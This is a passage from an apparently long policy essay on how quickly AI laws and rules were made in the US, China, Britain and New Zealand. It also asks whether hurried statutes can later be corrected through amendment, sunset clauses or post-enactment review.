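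Most of the deliberation therefore came after the vote. A task force heard from businesses and consumer groups and reported in February 2025 that they agreed on some changes and were far apart on others. A bill to amend the act failed that spring. In a special session in August, negotiators again failed to agree on new wording, so the legislature only postponed the act's effective date to 30 June 2026. In December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, citing Colorado's act as an example of what was wrong with them.

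In May 2026, before the act had applied to anyone, legislators replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and relies more on telling people when a computer has helped to make a decision about them. Nobody learned whether the original duty would have worked, so it is hard to call the replacement a correction. The first postponement did not resolve the dispute, because the same groups came back with the same disagreements. Legislators had found the votes for the original bill in four weeks, which was too little time to settle what it should require.

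### China's generative AI rules

China's internet regulator published draft rules for generative AI services on 11 April 2023. It took comments for a month and issued the final version, jointly with six other agencies, in July. The process was much faster than for most of the American rules described earlier, but the text still changed a great deal.

China's draft AI rules required AI-generated content to be true and accurate. No developer could have guaranteed this, since language models sometimes invent facts. The final rules call for providers to take effective measures to make content more accurate. The draft also gave providers three months to retrain a model after users reported banned output, and the final version dropped the deadline. The final rules exempt developers that do not offer a service to the public in China, such as research laboratories. The draft required a security assessment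 for every service offered to the public, but the final rules require one only for services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people.

The accuracy change was a correction even from the regulator's point of view, because a rule that everyone breaks does little to help officials decide whom to punish. Dropping the retraining deadline might be a correction or a weakening, depending on how quickly developers could have met it. The research exemption narrowed the rules but also clarified their purpose.

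Comments may not have caused these changes. Chinese companies and legal scholars criticised the draft in public, but the regulator did not publish the comments with its answers, which an American agency would have to do. The national planning commission and the science ministry, which care about economic growth and research, also signed the final rules and may have argued for the same changes in private.

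The rules took effect in August 2023, and the regulator began approving chatbots for public release within weeks. By the end of 2024 it had registered 302 generative AI services. A month-long comment period was evidently enough to remove an impossible requirement. The censorship rules stayed in the final text, and the comment period was less suited to testing them because critics in China could not safely ask for their removal.

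### A chip rule that took effect before the comments

The US Commerce Department published its AI Diffusion rule in January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The rule let eighteen close allies buy advanced AI chips with few limits, capped sales to most other countries, and blocked almost all sales to countries under arms embargoes, including China.

Export controls are exempt from notice and comment, so the department made the rule effective immediately and invited comments for 120 days. Companies did not have to comply with most of it until 15 May, the day the comment period closed. The chip maker Nvidia complained that officials had written the rule in secret. Some European governments objected that the caps split the EU's single market, since the favoured allies included Germany but not Poland.

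On 13 May, two days before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It called the rule too complicated and said the caps had insulted friendly countries. Companies and governments had already spent four months preparing for the rule.

The Biden administration gained very little by skipping comment. The usual reason for secrecy is that announcing a proposal gives buyers time to stockpile chips, but the rule gave them four months anyway. If the department had asked for comments first, somebody would surely have pointed out the problem with the single market. The new administration would probably have dropped an unfinished proposal too, so the change of president matters more to this case than the missing comments.

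The exemption also made the rule easy to remove, because courts have much less power to review changes to export controls than to review the repeal of an ordinary rule.

### The closed forums of 2023

The US Senate began its main work on AI in private. Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, invited technology executives, academics and campaigners to nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023. The forums were open to senators but closed to the public and reporters. Senator Hawley called the first one a cocktail party for big technology companies. In May 2024 Schumer and three colleagues published a report recommending at least $32 billion a year for AI research and innovation.

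Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, argue that holding the meetings in secret was a serious mistake. They run the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research group that had asked Schumer in June 2023 to open the meetings. They write that outsiders could not check the executives' claims, and that the report contained little about safeguards. Bills on election deepfakes, high-risk AI systems and personal data then failed, despite support from both parties. Hickok and Rotenberg think public hearings would have helped the press and the public understand why the bills mattered.

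Their criticism of the record is convincing. Senators who missed a forum have no full transcript to read, and an opponent cannot correct a claim that nobody wrote down. It is less clear that secrecy caused the bills to fail. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Senators Blumenthal and Hawley were holding public hearings on AI during the same months, and their bill did not pass either. Curry and Lee's interviews also suggest that private talks can make compromise easier, though the forums did not produce a compromise that became law.

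### A moratorium on state laws

In May 2025 the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a clause to President Trump's main tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The committee approved it in a 26-hour markup that was mostly about health insurance. A subcommittee held a hearing on AI regulation a week later, and the House passed the bill the next morning by 215 votes to 214.

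Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican, said afterwards that she had not known about the clause and would have voted against the bill because of it. Her vote against it would have defeated the bill that day, although House leaders would probably have found a replacement, since two Republicans who supported the bill missed the vote. Still, this is a rare case of a member admitting that she would have decided differently with more information.

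The Senate considered the bill under budget rules that prevent a filibuster and bar provisions without a real effect on spending. To satisfy these rules, Senator Ted Cruz tied the moratorium to federal money for broadband. A compromise to shorten the moratorium to five years collapsed, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

Those budget rules also let senators offer as many amendments as they like, whereas the House had allowed none from ordinary members. Opponents could therefore force a vote on the moratorium alone, which they won easily. State attorneys general and Republican governors had also had several weeks to read the text and protest. People who think states should keep their AI laws until Congress has written a replacement would say the Senate corrected an error. Supporters of the moratorium would say the Senate blocked a useful rule, but they had not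 held the hearings that might have won over opponents.

The idea returned in a different form in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill that would override state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. In return, developers of the most advanced models would face federal duties. A three-year limit with federal rules is a more balanced bargain than ten years without them, though a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The bill could affect state laws such as SB 53.

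### House bills waiting for a vote

Obernolte and Trahan handled this draft more openly than the House had handled the moratorium. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte unveils bipartisan AI framework* (2026) describes the 269-page draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which they released to collect views from industry, researchers and the public before introducing a bill. Seven weeks later, on 23 July, they and four colleagues introduced part of it separately as the FRONTIER Act. The FRONTIER Act would require risk plans, independent audits and safety incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

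In June the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill to give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation a basis in law (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). By 17 September committees had cleared 11 AI bills, including one with the FRONTIER Act's main requirements, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). The House passed a bill on data centres and electricity prices that week, so it had time for technology measures its leaders wanted to bring up.

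The Senate was no closer. John Thune, the majority leader, was writing a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar, and Cruz hoped to hold a markup. But Roll Call quotes Cruz asking, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, opposed overriding state laws if the federal standard was weak. John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, did not expect a vote soon.

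The wait for a floor vote is the clearest case of procedure adding only delay. The committees had already done the work that informs members and improves a text. The remaining obstacle was that party leaders, and a president who opposed new restrictions, preferred current law. Tsebelis calls such actors veto players, and more hearings would not have changed what they wanted. Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends in early January will lapse. Its sponsors can reintroduce the text and use what they learned, but a new committee will have to approve it.

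Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026), a Reuters report, says Trahan will push for independent evaluation of leading models and clearer liability for harm. Democrats will also be able to compel executives to testify. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both chambers. One policy analyst told Reuters that Democrats might attach AI rules to bills that Congress has to pass every year. House Republicans used a similar method for the moratorium, which senators removed in 2025, and senators could also remove an unexamined clause from a Democratic bill.

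### A committee for AI

Several Democratic senators think Congress is badly organised to handle AI. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico called in September for a bipartisan select committee to coordinate AI policy (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). In his November letter, Hickenlooper suggested a select committee with enough power and resources to help the Senate keep up. In December, Slotkin (2026) of Michigan proposed a joint committee of both chambers with "full power to pass laws", like the one Congress created for nuclear energy in the 1940s. A committee cannot pass laws by itself, so she presumably means the power to send bills to the floor.

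Whether a new committee would help depends largely on whether existing committees keep their power to block bills. Suppose an AI testing bill needs approval from three committees, and each has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing. The bill then has a 51 per cent chance of passing all three. If a single AI committee replaced them, the chance would rise to 80 per cent. If Congress added the AI committee and left the others with their current powers, it would fall to 41 per cent.

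A committee that could only hold hearings could not block bills, but its members might use the hearings more to make speeches than to gather information. Park found that members grandstand more when they have less power over legislation. Hickenlooper wants the committee to keep a "constant spotlight" on AI and to position Democrats as the party Americans trust on it. Those aims might suit a campaign better than the bipartisan work Luján has in mind.

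The nuclear precedent is mixed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 set up the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which could report bills to both chambers at once. Its members became experts, and the committee produced the 1954 rewrite of the act. But it also became a promoter of the nuclear industry, and critics thought it paid too little attention to safety. Congress abolished it in 1977. That same year the House set up the temporary energy committee that Gilligan and Krehbiel used as an example of the bargain working. A temporary committee has less time to become attached to an industry, so a select committee with a fixed end date and the power to report bills might combine the advantages of both committees.

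### The White House accord

The quickest route avoided Congress. On 29 September 2026, the day Luján's proposal appeared in the press, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump, called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump described it as an agreement to "self-police" and promised that the government would not limit AI development, according to the Associated Press.

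Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Microsoft and Amazon are not on the list. If the companies keep their promise, they will have outside audits within about three months of signing. Congress has worked for three years without passing an audit requirement, and California removed one from its law.

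The accord has no penalties of its own, and a later president could abandon it. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, so it might bring a case against a firm that publicly promised an audit and did not conduct one. But the commission would have to show that the promise misled people, which is harder than enforcing a plain legal duty.

There was no public draft, so outsiders had no chance to comment on the terms. They might have pointed out a problem with the timetable. The companies must hire their auditors by the end of December, but the minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors will start work without knowing what to check.

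## Whether a hurried statute can be corrected later

Van Hollen's plan to pass AI rules now and a fuller framework later depends on Congress returning to the subject, as does much of the case for speed. Congress regularly amends its laws, so it is reasonable to hope that it will. But research on which laws change, and when, suggests that Congress often amends them because power has shifted, whether or not anyone has found a mistake.

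### How long American laws last

Some significant laws keep their original terms for decades, while Congress strengthens or weakens others soon after passing them. Maltzman and Shipan (2008), in *Change, Continuity, and the Evolution of the Law*, found that Congress was more likely to amend a law passed under divided government or when the House and Senate were far apart ideologically. Later elections and court rulings also mattered. The researchers' project report on Grantome, a database of research grants, adds that less divisive and less complex laws lasted longer.

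By these measures, an AI law passed in 2027 would probably be changed early. Democrats will control both chambers, which should help it last, but the need for a Republican president's signature and the complicated subject both make early changes more likely. An early amendment could correct a mistake, but it could equally come from opponents who never liked the law.

Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell studied every federal domestic programme created between 1971 and 2003 and found, in *After Enactment* (2010), that the party balance in later Congresses strongly influenced which programmes survived. Outright repeals of major laws are rarer. In *Parties, Preferences, and Congressional Organization* (2015), Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead counted 89 between 1877 and 2012, or about two every three years. Repeals came in bursts, usually when the majority party was united and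 had just returned from a long spell in the minority, according to LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015). A party in that position may well repeal a bad law, but it would also repeal a good one it had always opposed.

Michelle Whyman's doctoral dissertation, *The roots of legislative durability* (2016), comes closest to directly testing whether procedure affects how long laws last. She traced all 268,935 provisions of federal law Congress passed between 1789 and 2012. The most durable had gone through long deliberation and, normally, several committees in each chamber. Congress had voted on them before the last moments of a session, usually under open rules and without unrelated provisions attached. They also tended to concern subjects that, unlike AI, Congress already knew well.

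There is good evidence that hurried provisions have shorter lives, but it doesn't prove that careful procedure prevents mistakes, because Congress may hurry the kinds of provision that wouldn't last anyway, such as deals that members make at the end of a session to keep the government open. Long life is also an imperfect sign of quality, since legislatures leave useless laws in place too.

Whyman found that compromise makes law last, but Maltzman and Shipan found that laws written by diverse coalitions were less durable. Both could be right, since Congress can amend a large law soon after passing it and still leave most of its provisions unchanged.

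### Why mistakes stay in force

Tsebelis's veto players can block a correction as easily as they can block a bill. In the earlier example, the House's ideal strictness for AI testing is 8, the Senate's is 6, the president's is 3 and current law is at 2. Suppose an accident alarms the president and moves his ideal to 4. He will now accept anything up to 6, so Congress passes a law at 6. A year later the alarm has faded and his ideal is 3 again. He wants a weaker law, but the Senate already has its ideal, so the law stays at 6. Somebody would have to persuade the Senate to loosen the law if the tests turn out to be wasteful, or persuade the president to tighten it if they turn out to be too weak.

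A pure drafting error should be easier to fix, unless the law's opponents gain from it. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 offered subsidies for health insurance bought through an exchange "established by the State". Read literally, this excluded people in the 34 states that used the federal exchange. Republicans, who controlled the House from 2011, had no reason to repair the act because they wanted to repeal it. Congress held more than fifty votes on repeal between 2013 and 2016, but the act remained law. The Supreme Court settled the problem in 2015 by reading the phrase to include the federal exchange. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the act contained "more than a few examples of inartful drafting", and linked them to Congress having written key parts of it behind closed doors.

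A hurried statute can be hard to correct because the coalition behind it breaks up. Members retire, reporters turn to other stories, and few politicians can win votes by reopening a settled subject. Companies may also come to support a rule they once opposed. Suppose a testing rule costs each developer $50 million to set up and $5 million a year after that. Every developer may oppose it before the vote, but one that has already spent the $50 million may prefer to keep it, because any new competitor will have to spend the same amount.

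Some effects of a law outlast its repeal. In November 2021 New Zealand's parliament took one day to pass a bill requiring almost 40 per cent of the workforce to be vaccinated against Covid to keep their jobs. The government had ended the requirements by late 2022, but ending them could not undo a vaccination or give back a year's lost wages.

Congress can correct a law quickly in the right conditions. In 1988 it added cover for catastrophic illness to Medicare, the health programme for older Americans, and charged better-off pensioners extra tax to pay for it. After furious protests, Congress repealed the law the next year, a rare reversal described in Econlib's *The 1989 Repeal of an Entitlement*. The people who paid were organised, they voted, and they could see the cost on their tax forms. An AI law that slightly raises the price of software, or fails to prevent an accident that hasn't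 happened yet, would produce far less pressure. The Medicare law was also not hurried, since Congress had worked on it for more than a year.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause requires a law's supporters to get a renewal through every veto point, whereas opponents of an ordinary law must get a repeal through them. Gersen (2007), in *Temporary Legislation*, shows that temporary laws are much older than the term "sunset clause". Colonial legislatures had committees to report on expiring laws, and the US Constitution limits army funding to two years at a time. Alexander Hamilton defended that limit because it would force Congress to debate the army again and give the opposition a chance to warn the public.

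Gersen thinks legislators should normally use temporary laws for newly recognised risks. They know little about such risks at first, and an expiry date gives them a set time to apply what they have learned. Including an expiry date does not slow a bill's passage and may speed it up, because members who would oppose a permanent law might accept a temporary one.

Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, doubts that Congress learns anything when a temporary law comes up for renewal. Her main evidence is tax law, where fewer than two dozen provisions had expiry dates in the early 1990s. A congressional list from 2010 had 251, largely because a temporary tax cut looks cheaper in official estimates. Interest groups have to lobby, and often donate, every time their provision comes up for renewal. Businesses also find it hard to plan, which weakens the incentive Nielson described to invest in compliance.

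The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Kysar accepts that her objections are weaker for emergencies and experiments. Fagan and Faure (2012), in *The Role of Lawmakers, Lobbyists, and Scholars in the Normative Evaluation*, found her case compelling for taxes but thought she applied it too broadly. A sunset clause can make a tax law look cheaper, but that is not a reason to put one in an AI testing law, so the tax record is a poor guide to that kind of statute.

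A bigger difficulty is that legislators may compare a temporary law with its alternative instead of assessing its results. Jason Oh's *The Pivotal Politics of Temporary Legislation* (2015) argues that renewal depends on the permanent policy that would return if the law lapsed, and on whether key legislators could accept that policy. In the testing example, a law at 6 with a sunset clause would fall back to 2. The president, whose ideal is again 3, would reject any renewal above 4, so the new law would be at 4 or below. The clause would weaken the law without anyone having asked whether the tests worked.

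Whether a sunset clause helps therefore depends on how well the renewal vote separates good laws from bad ones. The hurried law described earlier has a two-in-three chance of doing 0.6 units of good a month and a one-in-three chance of doing 0.6 units of harm a month. In the table, Congress is assumed to keep every good law and repeal a fifth of the harmful ones when there is no sunset clause.

| Arrangement | Good laws still in force | Harmful laws still in force | Average value per month |
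|---|---|---|---|
| No sunset clause | 100% | 80% | 0.24 |
| Sunset, Congress pays no attention to results | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
| Sunset, weak review | 80% | 50% | 0.22 |
| Sunset, careful review | 80% | 20% | 0.28 |

The clause makes things worse unless the review is fairly good, because deadlock also kills some useful laws.

American surveillance powers are the best-known test of later correction. Congress passed the Patriot Act about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its provisions to expire at the end of 2005. Gersen describes an intense debate and a short extension before Congress renewed most of the provisions in March 2006. Congress made 14 of them permanent then, but kept expiry dates for the other two and a related power from 2004, and later postponed those dates several times.

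One of the three, Section 215, let investigators demand business records. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed that the National Security Agency was using it to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. The public had not known this when Congress renewed the power in 2010 and 2011. When the power was next due to expire, in June 2015, Congress passed a law ending the bulk collection. In March 2020 the House and Senate failed to agree on another renewal, and all three powers lapsed.

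The expiry date gave reformers a moment when the government would lose its powers if legislators did nothing. But the renewals did little to expose the programme, and the crucial information came from a leak. An AI law with a sunset clause would need its own source of information, such as a duty to publish test results well before the vote on renewal.

Sunset clauses have a mixed record elsewhere too. A US ban on certain assault weapons lapsed in 2004, ten years after Congress passed it, because its supporters could not get it extended. Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act became law eight days after the Birmingham pub bombings of 1974, and Parliament kept renewing or re-enacting it until a permanent law replaced it in 2001. By contrast, the sunset clause in the Banking (Special Provisions) Act, rushed through in February 2008 during the financial crisis, worked as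 intended. The House of Lords Constitution Committee's *Fast-track Legislation* (2009) records that the Lords spent almost three months on the Act's replacement, even though it had to pass before the emergency law expired.

### The Lords' questions for ministers

That committee had counted more than 30 fast-tracked bills in 20 years, which one witness put at under 5 per cent of the total. It accepted that Parliament sometimes has to hurry, and proposed safeguards that would take little time. When introducing a bill, a minister would make a statement to the Lords and answer eight questions, including why each part was urgent, whether existing law would be enough, whether outsiders and committees had been able to comment, and whether the bill had a sunset clause and arrangements for review. There would be a presumption in favour of a sunset clause, and a review within one year, or two at most.

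Ministers had told the committee they would rather judge sunset clauses case by case. The government leader in the Lords said people sometimes need the certainty of a permanent law. Kenneth Baker, the minister behind the Dangerous Dogs Act, called the clauses "quite draconian things" and preferred a report to Parliament after two years. The human rights group JUSTICE wanted both sunsets and reviews but, based on recent experience, doubted that either worked well.

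Governments have been more willing to answer the questions than to follow the presumption in favour of sunset clauses. They now commonly answer the questions in the explanatory notes to a fast-tracked bill, as they did for the Coronavirus Act 2020, which had a two-year limit on most of its powers. But in April 2025 Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day without a sunset clause, although opposition members had asked for one. The Lords can refuse to suspend the standing order that prevents them from taking several stages of a bill in one day, but the leader of the House admitted in 2009 that the motion to suspend it "usually just goes through".

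The Coronavirus Act also required a Commons vote every six months on whether to keep its temporary powers. These votes were a poor check. In May 2020 prosecutors reviewed all 44 charges brought under the act and found that every one was wrong, because there was no evidence that the people charged were potentially infectious. That September MPs debated the act for 90 minutes and kept the powers by 330 votes to 24. They had to accept or reject the temporary powers as a block, so they could not remove the one that police were misusing. Ministers ended that power in late 2021.

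A review of this kind does not delay a statute, because it happens after the statute passes. Its value is limited by the choices it offers MPs, who could have done more with a shorter debate on a motion they could amend.

American states have long used sunset laws, which typically make legislative staff or auditors review a law or board every four to twelve years and recommend keeping, changing or ending it, according to the Mercatus Center (2015), a research centre at George Mason University. The reviews do take place, but legislatures often ignore them. Occupational licensing is a common target, yet the economists Robert Thornton and Edward Timmons found only eight cases in about 40 years of a state dropping the licensing requirement for an occupation. Customers pay higher prices because of licensing but don't turn up to oppose it, so the reviews mostly draw hairdressers, plumbers and other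 workers defending their licences.

### New Zealand's argument about urgent laws

New Zealand has no second chamber, so a bill that skips select committee may get no outside scrutiny. Bentley (2022), in *Expediting Democratic, Civil and Political Rights*, counted 17 Covid bills that parliament passed between March 2020 and September 2021, 12 of which skipped select committee. The earliest bills passed with every party's consent, but opposition parties later voted against bills partly because of the rush.

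Parliament promptly reviewed one of these laws, the COVID-19 Public Health Response Act, which it had passed in two days in May 2020. People objected strongly to a clause that let police enter marae, Māori meeting grounds, without a warrant. Bentley notes that some Māori experts had been given only hours to comment on a draft. A select committee then inquired into how the act was working and reported in July. The act also lapsed unless Parliament renewed it every 90 days. This is close to what the Lords committee wanted, and it shows that a legislature can review a law within weeks if its members want to.

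Bentley proposes that urgent lawmaking routinely include review after enactment, as well as an early announcement of the policy and quick comments from experts on the draft. The steps before enactment need not cause delay. The government announced its vaccination scheme five weeks before it introduced the one-day bill in November 2021, and could have held a hearing in that time.

In 2023 the New Zealand Law Society asked parliament to adopt a general rule for reviewing laws after they pass. Under one version, a select committee would automatically examine, within a fixed time, any law passed under urgency. Under another, urgency would be one of several triggers for a review, along with petitions and criticism from judges. The committee that reviews parliament's rules rejected the idea, according to interest.co.nz's *Questions raised and thoughts aired about legislation rushed through parliament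 under urgency*. David Seymour, who led the opposition ACT party, said, "Rushed law is almost always bad law." Labour's leader, Chris Hipkins, defended his government's use of urgency that year, saying the bills had been in preparation for a long time.

ACT joined the government after that year's election, and ministers have kept using urgency heavily since. Parties seem to dislike urgency mainly in opposition, which may explain why a rule that would bind whoever is in power has so few backers. The interest.co.nz article also cites a law student's argument that parliament has too much to do. If he is right, compulsory reviews would compete for the same scarce committee time.

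### Rules first, comments afterwards

Agencies can also act first and correct later. A US agency that has good cause to skip the usual comment period can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once, and ask for comments afterwards. The chip export rule of January 2025 was an interim final rule. In theory, the agency can fix a mistake as soon as commenters point it out.

In 2012 the Government Accountability Office examined 123 major rules that agencies had issued without a proposal. The agencies had asked for comments on 77 of them, but in 26 of those cases, about a third, they never issued a follow-up rule or otherwise responded to the comments. Agencies that did respond often made changes to improve the rule. But an agency has little reason to hurry back to a rule that is already in force, and companies that have started to comply may prefer a flawed rule they know to a new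 one.

A British procedure called "made affirmative" creates a stronger incentive for review, because a minister's regulations take effect immediately but lapse unless Parliament approves them within a set period. Parliament can still be late, because days in recess don't count toward that period, as the House of Lords Constitution Committee noted. England's first Covid lockdown regulations took effect on 26 March 2020, and the Commons did not debate them until 4 May.

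### Leaving the details to an agency

Congress can also pass a short statute quickly and let an agency fill in the technical details and update them without a new law. But this moves the delay from the legislature to the agency, and the updating can go badly, as it has in workplace safety.

When Congress created OSHA in 1970, it gave the agency two years to adopt existing industry and federal standards without notice and comment. In 1971 OSHA adopted thousands of them at once, including limits on workers' exposure to several hundred chemicals. Most of those limits came from a professional association's 1968 list. OSHA revoked more than 900 trivial requirements in 1978, after years of ridicule.

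The chemical limits were harder to change. In 1989 OSHA tried to tighten or add limits for 376 substances in a single rule. An appeals court struck the rule down in 1992 because the agency had not shown that each new limit was needed and feasible. OSHA went back to the 1971 limits, and most of them still apply.

Congress had let OSHA skip the procedure when adopting the limits but not when correcting them. A legislature that wants a quick AI rule to be easy to fix would have to make correcting it at least as quick as adopting it. The EU AI Act partly does this by letting the Commission change the 10²⁵ threshold itself, unless Parliament or the Council objects. Under California's SB 53, the state's technology department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.
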